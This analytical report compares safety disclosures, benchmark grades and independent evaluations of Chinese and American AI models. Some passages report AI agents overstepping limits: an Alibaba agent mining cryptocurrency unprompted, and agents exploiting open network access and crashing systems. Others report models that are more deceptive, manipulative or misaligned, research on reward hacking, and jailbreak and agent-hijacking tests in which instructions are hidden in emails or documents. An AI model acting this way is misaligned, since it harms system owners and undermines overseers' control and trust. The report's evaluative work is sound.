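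- AIR-Bench, which Stanford also hosts, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. The score is the share of requests that the model properly refuses.
- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness, with more than 30 datasets.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a dashboard of six tests. They cover attacks on AI agents, hazardous virology questions, overconfidence, lying under pressure and harmful behaviour in text-based games.

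The institute took these results from the benchmarks' own sites in May 2026. Higher scores are better on the first three benchmarks and worse on the last.

| Company | Model | HELM Safety (0 to 1) | AIR-Bench (0 to 1) | TrustLLM (0 to 1) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
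| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The two countries are much closer on these tests than in the overall grades. Alibaba has the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench. The three Chinese models average 0.86 on HELM Safety, compared with 0.92 for the four American models. The Chinese average is higher on AIR-Bench, at 0.86 compared with 0.83, and both averages are 0.58 on TrustLLM.

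Only the Center for AI Safety's tests show a clear American lead. American models average 45 and Chinese models 57, where lower is better, but Google doesn't share that lead. On the test of lying under pressure, Google's model scored 53.8, worse than all three Chinese models, while Z.ai's 15.8 was slightly better than Anthropic's 17.1. On the virology questions, Google, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all scored between 98 and 100, close to the worst possible result, while Anthropic and xAI scored in the low forties.

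Google's average of 0.87 in HELM Safety leaves out its model's score of zero on the discrimination test. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70, lower than DeepSeek's. A zero on a multiple-choice test probably means that the model's answers were in the wrong format, so there is a case for leaving it out. But Mistral's 0.14 on the same test, also worse than guessing, counts towards its average.

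Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must be wrong, because its model scored at least 0.81 on all four parts of the benchmark. xAI's average is also 0.77, so someone may have copied the figure from the wrong column. Alibaba's result from the Center for AI Safety leaves out the test of attacks on agents, for which Alibaba had no score. That is one of the harder tests, and four of the seven models tested on it scored 75 or worse.

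The benchmarks also treat refusals differently. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. Z.ai's model ranked first on AIR-Bench but last on the part of HELM Safety that also checks whether a model helps with harmless requests.

Reviewers marked Meta and xAI down for real-world harm. They cited the sexualised images, some of them of children, that users made with Grok, and Meta's record on child safety, including a jury's $375 million penalty. The benchmarks don't explain the two companies' low grades. Meta had no result on any of the four benchmarks, so its D- rests on the other five indicators. xAI's model was average on three and better than all the Chinese models on the fourth.

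The known incidents at the Chinese companies were less serious. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records open to anyone on the internet, and an Alibaba agent began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. But lawsuits and investigations by American journalists revealed many of the worst American cases. Chinese companies face fewer lawsuits and less investigative reporting, at least in sources that the institute's staff would easily find, so their record may look better than it is.

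The C- grades are therefore weak evidence that Chinese models behave more safely than Meta's or xAI's. They do show that the Chinese companies' overall grades are low mostly because of other domains. Current Harms accounts for about a third of the total for both Z.ai and Alibaba.

The institute says readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks miss effects such as AI-associated psychosis and damage to education.

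### What changed since Winter 2025

In the previous edition, from December 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. The scores of these five companies have since moved further apart.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
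| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |

Among the leaders, Anthropic kept its C+, Google DeepMind kept its C, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. Mistral is new to the index.

The Chinese companies' average fell from 1.04 to 0.74, and DeepSeek accounts for about three fifths of the fall. Alibaba's score fell too little to change its letter grade.

The institute gives some reasons for the changes at the American companies. Meta published a fuller safety framework and more test results, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after it reorganised its leadership. At xAI, reviewers found "gaping holes" in the testing and no sign that earlier work on extreme risks had continued. The Grok images and the missing survey answers probably counted against the company too.

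There is much less for the Chinese companies. The institute lists no progress by DeepSeek and gives it the same three recommendations, word for word, as Z.ai and Alibaba: publish a safety framework, do more than follow government guidance, and set up a whistleblowing policy. This may explain DeepSeek's low grade, but not why its score more than halved in about seven months.

A change in the method could be part of the explanation. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and kept the other 35. Both are in the Current Harms domain, so they could directly lower only that domain's score.

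DeepSeek's overall score fell by 0.55, a total of 3.3 points across the six domains. Current Harms could account for the whole drop only if DeepSeek had earned an A there in the previous edition, which is hard to believe of a company with a D average. xAI would have needed at least a B there to explain its own drop. Both companies' scores must have fallen in several domains.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. One of the seven, Robert Trager of Oxford, was new to the panel. Reviewers might also expect more of companies as their models become more capable, so a company that changed nothing would lose marks. The institute quotes Russell as saying that the race to build more capable models has become more extreme and that companies have backed away from earlier commitments.

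DeepSeek also had a new flagship model, V4, for which the staff found no published dangerous-capability evaluations. These facts are not enough to tell how much of the fall reflects worse safety practice at DeepSeek and how much reflects harsher grading of the same practice.

### How much the reviewers' judgement matters

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the reviewers agreed. For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues published how often their two scorers gave the same answer. Disagreement is likely to be greater on the Safety Index, because each reviewer both chooses the weights and judges the evidence.

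The reviewers' comments show that they sometimes disagreed. The institute had found little about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation. All three companies got an F in that domain, but their average scores could be quite different.

Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba's, a gap too small to make their order meaningful. As a rough calculation, suppose five reviewers graded each domain. If one of them raised a company from a D to a D+ in one domain, the company's score in that domain would rise by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01.

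A possible filing error could matter more than that. In the grading sheet on incidents, Alibaba's entry includes a detailed survey answer about emergency planning, which describes a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and a 24-hour duty roster. But Alibaba never returned the survey. Z.ai did, and the institute lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths, so this may be Z.ai's answer in the wrong row. If it is, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's emergency planning.

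Z.ai's lead of 0.23 over xAI is harder to attribute to chance. With five reviewers grading each of six domains, 23 of xAI's 30 grades would have to rise by a step to close it. But the lead depends on one domain, Current Harms, without which both companies would score roughly 0.7. The grades support the claim that xAI did no better than the best Chinese companies, but not that it is clearly less safe overall.

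The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that giving experts discretion is in tension with keeping the grades consistent. It could ease that tension without naming anyone by publishing the range of grades in each domain or the number of reviewers behind each average.

Several reviewers have also taken strong public positions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's web page. A panel with different views might have graded every company more generously in Existential Safety, where six of the nine got an F. That would raise the scores but wouldn't necessarily change the companies' ranking.

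### Grading what companies choose to say

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also chose indicators partly by whether it could find evidence that distinguished the companies. For example, it doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose the amount.

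Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and its answers show that public evidence can miss safety practices. The staff found no public plan for monitoring models that Z.ai uses internally, but the company said in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and watches the models' outputs live for suspicious behaviour. The reviewers had no way to know whether DeepSeek and Alibaba do the same.

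The extra information didn't raise Z.ai's grade above an F in Existential Safety, the domain that includes internal monitoring, though it may have raised the score within that grade. In Safety Frameworks, reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a dedicated safety team, which Z.ai said in the survey had more than ten technical staff.

Answering honestly can also hurt a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on its model only after its employees were already using it widely, and reviewers criticised the delay. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided that criticism because the institute's staff could find nothing about the timing of their tests. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed the timing, but it also recorded in its grading sheet that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

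The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western publishing habits. The summaries help reviewers understand why a document might be missing, but not what it would have contained.

### The institute's stake in its own index

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern the institute's own work: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. The grading sheet's description of the second indicator doesn't mention the institute's role in the statement.

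The survey indicator is defensible because the institute publishes companies' responses in full, which gives the public information it would not otherwise have. But the responses already count as evidence under other indicators, so a company that answers can benefit twice.

The indicator on the superintelligence statement is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, since a company can oppose a ban and still be open. The institute argues that signing commits a company publicly to restraint, particularly when its leaders sign.

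Z.ai, a Chinese company, benefits most from these two indicators because no other company has a strong claim to credit on both. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, and no leader of any other company in the index did. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. Z.ai also answered the survey.

The two indicators have little effect on the grades. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators evenly, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, and going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 points. Google DeepMind is 1.13 points ahead of Z.ai, so removing the two indicators wouldn't move any company out of the top three, but it could easily put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai.

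The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That aim gives it a reason to grade strictly, but it grades American companies strictly too. It announced that inadequate safety is a global problem, with one failing company each from the United States, China and Europe, so it is probably not trying to embarrass Chinese developers in particular.

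## Test results that companies publish with their models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all got an F in the Risk Assessment part of the AI Safety Index. The reviewers had almost no published test results from these companies to grade. SemiAnalysis searched for such results across a much larger set of Chinese models and also found very few.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis checked were for use in products and 116 were research models. The researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were public. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

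A qualifying result could be a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore qualify by publishing how often its model refuses harmful requests, without testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The Indian Express reports that 31 releases (3.6%) had a qualifying result. Only nine (1.1% of all releases) had one at or before launch. For the other 22, the result was published after people could already use the model. DeepSeek's R1 is probably one of these, since its paper in Nature appeared after the model's release.

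Besides these 31 releases, 813 had no safety disclosure, and the remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that met the definition.

### Why 3.6% is hard to interpret

AI companies often release a model in several sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not count tests of the flagship toward the others. Suppose a company releases a model in five sizes, each in a basic version and a version trained for conversation, and publishes thorough safety tests of only the largest conversational one. It gets credit for one of its ten releases, a rate of 10%. If it had released only that model, the same tests would have given it a rate of 100%.

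The rule makes sense because a small version of a model can behave differently from a large one. But it also makes a company's rate depend heavily on how many versions it releases. SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank companies, since companies name and divide up their models differently.

Counting model families instead of individual releases could change the overall figure a lot. If the 857 releases came in families of ten, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, about 36% of the families would have a published result. That is the highest possible figure for families of that size, and the true figure could be much lower. Leaving out all 116 research models would matter far less, raising the rate only to 4.2% even if every result was for a product model.

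The count also includes models from as far back as 2021, before safety frameworks existed. These older models probably lower the rate, and would probably lower an American rate too. A figure for 2026 alone would better reflect what Chinese companies do now.

The rate for American companies, which is missing, might be lower than expected. For example, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more details of its tests. Under a strict rule, results in the older report would not count for the newer model.

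SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding avoids most of the problems above because a count of zero stays the same regardless of how many versions the companies released or how one groups them.

### Tests that the public can't see

A company may test a model without publishing the results, as Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. According to Arab 48, for instance, DeepSeek writes in a public document about how it trains its models that it evaluates them for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. That may be true, but the statement doesn't include results for any particular model.

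The safety assessment report that a Chinese company submits to register a chatbot is more than 100 pages long, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. But these reports may not cover the most severe dangers, because no binding national rule explicitly requires companies to assess those dangers.

The Future of Life Institute recorded a similar case at Z.ai. The company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but the institute found no description of those evaluations.

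When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its system card mentioned no safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* took this as a sign that the company had not done any, but conceded that it might have kept the results private.

Transformer also argued that testing before release matters more for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can add refusals or ban users when it discovers a problem, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. That may well be right, but a company would need to run a dangerous-capability evaluation to check.

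Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This is one likely reason for the lack of published results, since a company that tests its models to satisfy a regulator has little reason to show the results to anyone else.

### Flagship models compared

Comparing one flagship model per company avoids the problem of variants. The Future of Life Institute collected what each company had published about its flagship by early June 2026. Some of these models are older than the ones in the institute's benchmark results. For example, the institute used GLM-5 here rather than GLM-5.1, and Grok 4.1 rather than Grok 4.3. Most of the companies have since released newer models.

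The table gives each company's own conclusion about four kinds of risk. Loss of control here means signs that a model might deceive people or work against them.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Speeding up AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | needs strong safeguards; can't help create new kinds of weapon | similar to the previous model | below the company's threshold | risk "very low" |
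| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | below High | no evidence of severe problems |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | below the warning level | above the warning level, below the danger level | below the warning level | below the warning level |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | high without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | moderate | moderate or lower, assessed with loss of control | moderate or lower |
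| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | scores, but no risk level | scores, but no risk level | nothing | scores, but no risk level |
| DeepSeek V4 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | nothing | one score, presented as a capability | nothing | nothing |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The five American companies published results in 19 of their 20 cells, while the three Chinese companies published one number across their 12. Compared with the 3.6% figure, this is much stronger evidence that American companies disclose more. But the French company Mistral published nothing on any of the four risks, so Chinese companies are not the only ones that disclose little.

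The ratings are not comparable between companies because each company sets its own scale. OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high" are different standards, so a model that one company rates as moderate could be more dangerous than a model that another rates as high.

### What the American companies tested

To test whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to try to get dangerous help from it. They found the model good at drawing together published research but weak at anything that needed a new approach, and too confident that difficult steps would work. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be sure whether the model could help someone produce known weapons, and it kept its stronger safeguards.

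OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on finding what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures. Experts wrote 52 procedures with three questions about each, and OpenAI compared the model with 12 PhD holders. The questions are hard even for specialists, since an expert who did better than 80% of the group scored only 36.4%. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro gives accurate and usable information, but not instructions complete enough to help an attacker through the critical stages.

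Hacking tests range from puzzles to simulated attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and on widely used, well-defended software. The model made real progress but couldn't build a complete working attack without help, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical. Anthropic disclosed that, while training Opus 4.7, it had experimented with making the model worse at hacking.

Companies test whether a model can speed up AI research because such a model could help build more dangerous successors faster than people can evaluate them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and on 20 problems that had each delayed its research by at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of a set of seven research tasks that each take a person several hours, leaving out the other two because they required internet access.

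Loss of control is the least settled area. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini could act without being noticed and whether it understood its own situation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, meaning it acted against its developers' intentions more often. Companies don't usually advertise such results, so this one suggests that system cards are more than marketing.

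A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. In some of their tests, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI therefore also used versions with refusals reduced or removed. The institute found no description from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba of how they tried to bring out the full abilities of their flagship models.

### Gaps in the American reports

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model. Such trials matter because a model can do well on written questions about biology without being much use to someone in a laboratory. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for laboratory trials, but its evidence came from a trial that included an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has not reported a randomised trial since GPT-5.

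Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had already criticised Anthropic for a missing trial. Trials with people take time, and Anthropic released the two models within a few months of each other. It might reasonably argue that the later model was too similar to need a new trial. But readers have to infer how much Opus 4.7 helps an attacker from the results for Opus 4.6.

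The Future of Life Institute also found no company that had hired outsiders to check its internal evaluations. Several American companies let outsiders run separate tests, but those tests don't show whether a company reported its internal results accurately or chose tests that were hard enough.

Some of the tests have become too easy to show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, because models already get nearly everything right. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly maxed out almost all tests of this type. GPT-5.5 had done the same on OpenAI's set.

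Other conclusions depend more on judgement than on test scores. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for automating research partly because it had seen no sustained doubling in the speed of progress. It also relied on a senior official's impression, from talking to staff and watching them work, that the model couldn't replace experienced researchers. Anthropic tested the model on specific research tasks but didn't use the results in its decision. Outsiders can't repeat this assessment, although it may be the sensible way to answer the question.

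Google DeepMind made small changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final round of safety tests and the public release, and it disclosed and described them. OpenAI and Meta published nothing about whether their flagship models could manipulate people on a large scale, a risk that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tested.

xAI's disclosure is the weakest among the American companies. It released Grok 4 without a model card, and the card for Grok 4.1 covers all its dangerous-capability tests in about three pages, compared with 56 pages on the same subjects in Meta's report on Muse Spark. xAI found that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, but didn't set a level it would consider unacceptable. xAI would still score the same as Meta in a yes-or-no count like SemiAnalysis's.

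American companies also publish partly because they have to. California law, for example, requires large frontier developers to release summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

### GLM-5's score on a hacking test

The only Chinese result in the comparison comes from Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5. The model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute included the score in its grading sheet but noted that it was "not related to risk assessment".

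Anthropic also used CyberGym for Opus 4.7, and in that case the institute listed it among the company's safety tests. Anthropic compared the model's score with those of earlier models, ran other hacking tests and drew a conclusion about how dangerous the model was. Z.ai instead reported its score as evidence that GLM-5 is good at programming tasks. It did not say what score would worry it or what it would do if a later model reached that score.

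The institute's decision is reasonable for an index of safety practice, because a company that publishes a score to attract customers hasn't necessarily thought about who else might use the ability. But the 43.2% score is useful to someone who only wants to know how well GLM-5 can hack, whatever Z.ai's reason for publishing it. The score might also qualify under SemiAnalysis's definition, which accepts figures about dangerous capabilities.

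A score from an advertisement may, in one respect, be more reliable than one from a safety report. A company advertising its model has every reason to bring out the model's full ability, while a company testing for danger may prefer a low score, because a high one could mean extra safeguards or a delayed release.

Companies advertise only the abilities that customers want. Many report how well their models find software flaws, because businesses value that skill, but no company advertises its model's knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. A reader who relies on capability scores will therefore learn quite a lot about models' ability to hack but almost nothing about their ability to help make biological weapons.

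### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai treated its hacking scores differently six months later, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

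eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Z.ai published these scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
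|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as the two American models but is much worse at exploiting them. Z.ai marks the Fable 5 results "w/ fallback", which probably means Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If so, Fable 5 itself could be more capable than these results indicate.

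Z.ai's card is about as informative on hacking ability as an American one. Z.ai lists the software it used to run the model, the number of tasks, the time limits and the steps it took to stop the model from cheating. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the tests.

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities as "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company had expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to do this by having it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true if the training worked better than planned. Still, someone who reads only the card might think the ability appeared by accident.

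The card has no results for biological weapons or loss of control. It also gives no figures on how often the model refuses malicious requests, although Z.ai had just spent two weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards. Users know that the company thought the model was risky enough to delay, but not how well the safeguards worked or what would have led to a longer delay.

Z.ai released the weights at the end of the two weeks. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that the model's licence requires a security review for some large companies that offer it as a service. The delay may have given Z.ai's security partners time to find and fix flaws, but Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

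The case also weakens the argument that Chinese developers don't need to publish such tests because their models are behind. In July, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only in February.

### Other results from Chinese developers

Chinese companies sometimes publish unflattering results. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. Such a system can protect people who use DeepSeek's own website, but people who download the model's weights don't get it.

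Chinese developers' technical papers also describe AI agents misbehaving during training or testing. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found accounts of agents exploiting network access that their test environments had left open, and sometimes crashing the company's own systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming anyone else's systems. These accounts give outsiders some evidence about loss of control, but researchers noticed the behavior by chance, and a company that isn't looking for a problem can easily miss it.

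Alibaba's Qwen team went further in June 2026 with a paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when training continues for long enough towards an imperfect goal. The paper is frank about a serious problem, but it covers training methods in general, so someone deciding whether to use Qwen 3.5 Max would still not know how often that model does this.

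The Future of Life Institute praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, even though the institute's grading sheet lists no loss-of-control results for Qwen 3.5 Max. The institute may have had in mind research papers or Alibaba's account of an agent that mined cryptocurrency. If so, a search limited to flagship models' documents understates how much Alibaba discloses.

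Government policy may discourage some kinds of publication. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases instead. Colville sees this as evidence that companies can disclose only as much as the government allows. But China has specific rules about disclosing software vulnerabilities, so the case doesn't show that a company would get into trouble for publishing a safety test of its own model.

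AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab released the results of its evaluations for severe risks, together with its own plan for reducing those risks. The lab isn't one of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis covered, and it may have less to lose commercially from a bad result. But if a state-backed lab can publish such results, government secrecy alone is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not.

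## Independent tests of Chinese and American models

A company can publish nothing about safety and still have a model that behaves well, which outsiders can check by testing the model themselves. In these tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally resist misuse better than Chinese models, but the gap is narrower than the gap in published test results. In one broad comparison, Z.ai's models did about as well as xAI's and better than Google's.

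### Testing with the developer's help

Some outside testers get access from the developer, often before a model's release. Others test the model once it is public, without the developer's help.

Independent evaluators can test a model more deeply when its developer gives them access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes good access, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the code as a reference point. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for severe risks, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The evaluators should get enough access to do the job, which can include access to the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

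The clearest American cases are Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government's testing centre (CAISI) has tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so the companies must have cooperated. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have used outside testers too.

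There is much less evidence of outside testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey included six questions about testing before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the 2026 survey, so they could have testing arrangements that they haven't disclosed.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is Z.ai's two-week evaluation of GLM-5.3, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai worked with vetted security partners, but it chose them itself.

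A tester who needs a developer's permission may also lose some freedom to publish. METR doesn't take payment from companies for its evaluations, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before it came out.

Financial ties to AI developers raise a different problem. Gray Swan (2026), an American security company, launched a public tracker of model safety on 1 December. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA, which sells to many of the same companies.

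In Gray Swan's first findings, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gray Swan publishes the underlying results, so readers can check the ranking themselves.

Testers who work without the developer's help can publish what they like. With a closed model, however, they can test only the publicly available version, and they often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Open-weight models don't have this problem. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them unusually easy for outsiders to test.

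### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is one of the most detailed public tests of a Chinese model. The centre downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and finished its report on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model.

It first measured how capable the model was, since a weak model is less dangerous even if it never refuses. In one test, ExploitBench, a model gets a version of the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and the fix for a known security flaw in that software. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. Its score is the share of the steps towards a complete attack that it achieves across 41 flaws. The other test consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

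| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (%) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (%) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Two governments and the developer roughly agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI also found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks. Z.ai later reported that it scored 24.4% on ExploitBench.

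The results on safeguards were mixed. The centre wrote 30 hacking requests, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks in which it worked as an agent, with up to 300 turns to develop an attack. Nobody told the model the purpose was criminal. Security researchers do this kind of work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. The result shows that an attacker could get GLM-5.2's help by not mentioning a malicious purpose. It's harder to say how often a well-designed model should refuse such a task.

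GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave working ones.

The last set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models.

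### Is the comparison fair?

The safeguard tests compared the American and Chinese models under unequal conditions. The American models had all the protections of their public versions, including any filters the developer runs around the model. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had no additional filters, because that is how they would run if someone downloaded them.

This comparison is a reasonable test of how easily someone could misuse each model, since anyone can get the Chinese models without filters. It doesn't reliably show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because some of the American models' refusals may come from the filters. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, so someone using that service could have more protection than the assessment suggests.

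CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government is competing with China in AI. CAISI's background section on Z.ai reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it went public, which has little bearing on safety. CAISI has also evaluated DeepSeek's models and, in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of release. A government can influence public opinion of a rival's companies by choosing which models to test and which findings to emphasise, even if every number is right.

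The testers appear to have tried to be fair in the GLM-5.2 assessment. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and repeated two of its published tests to check that they were running the model properly. In the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. They reported results that reflect well on Z.ai, such as the model's resistance to hijacking.

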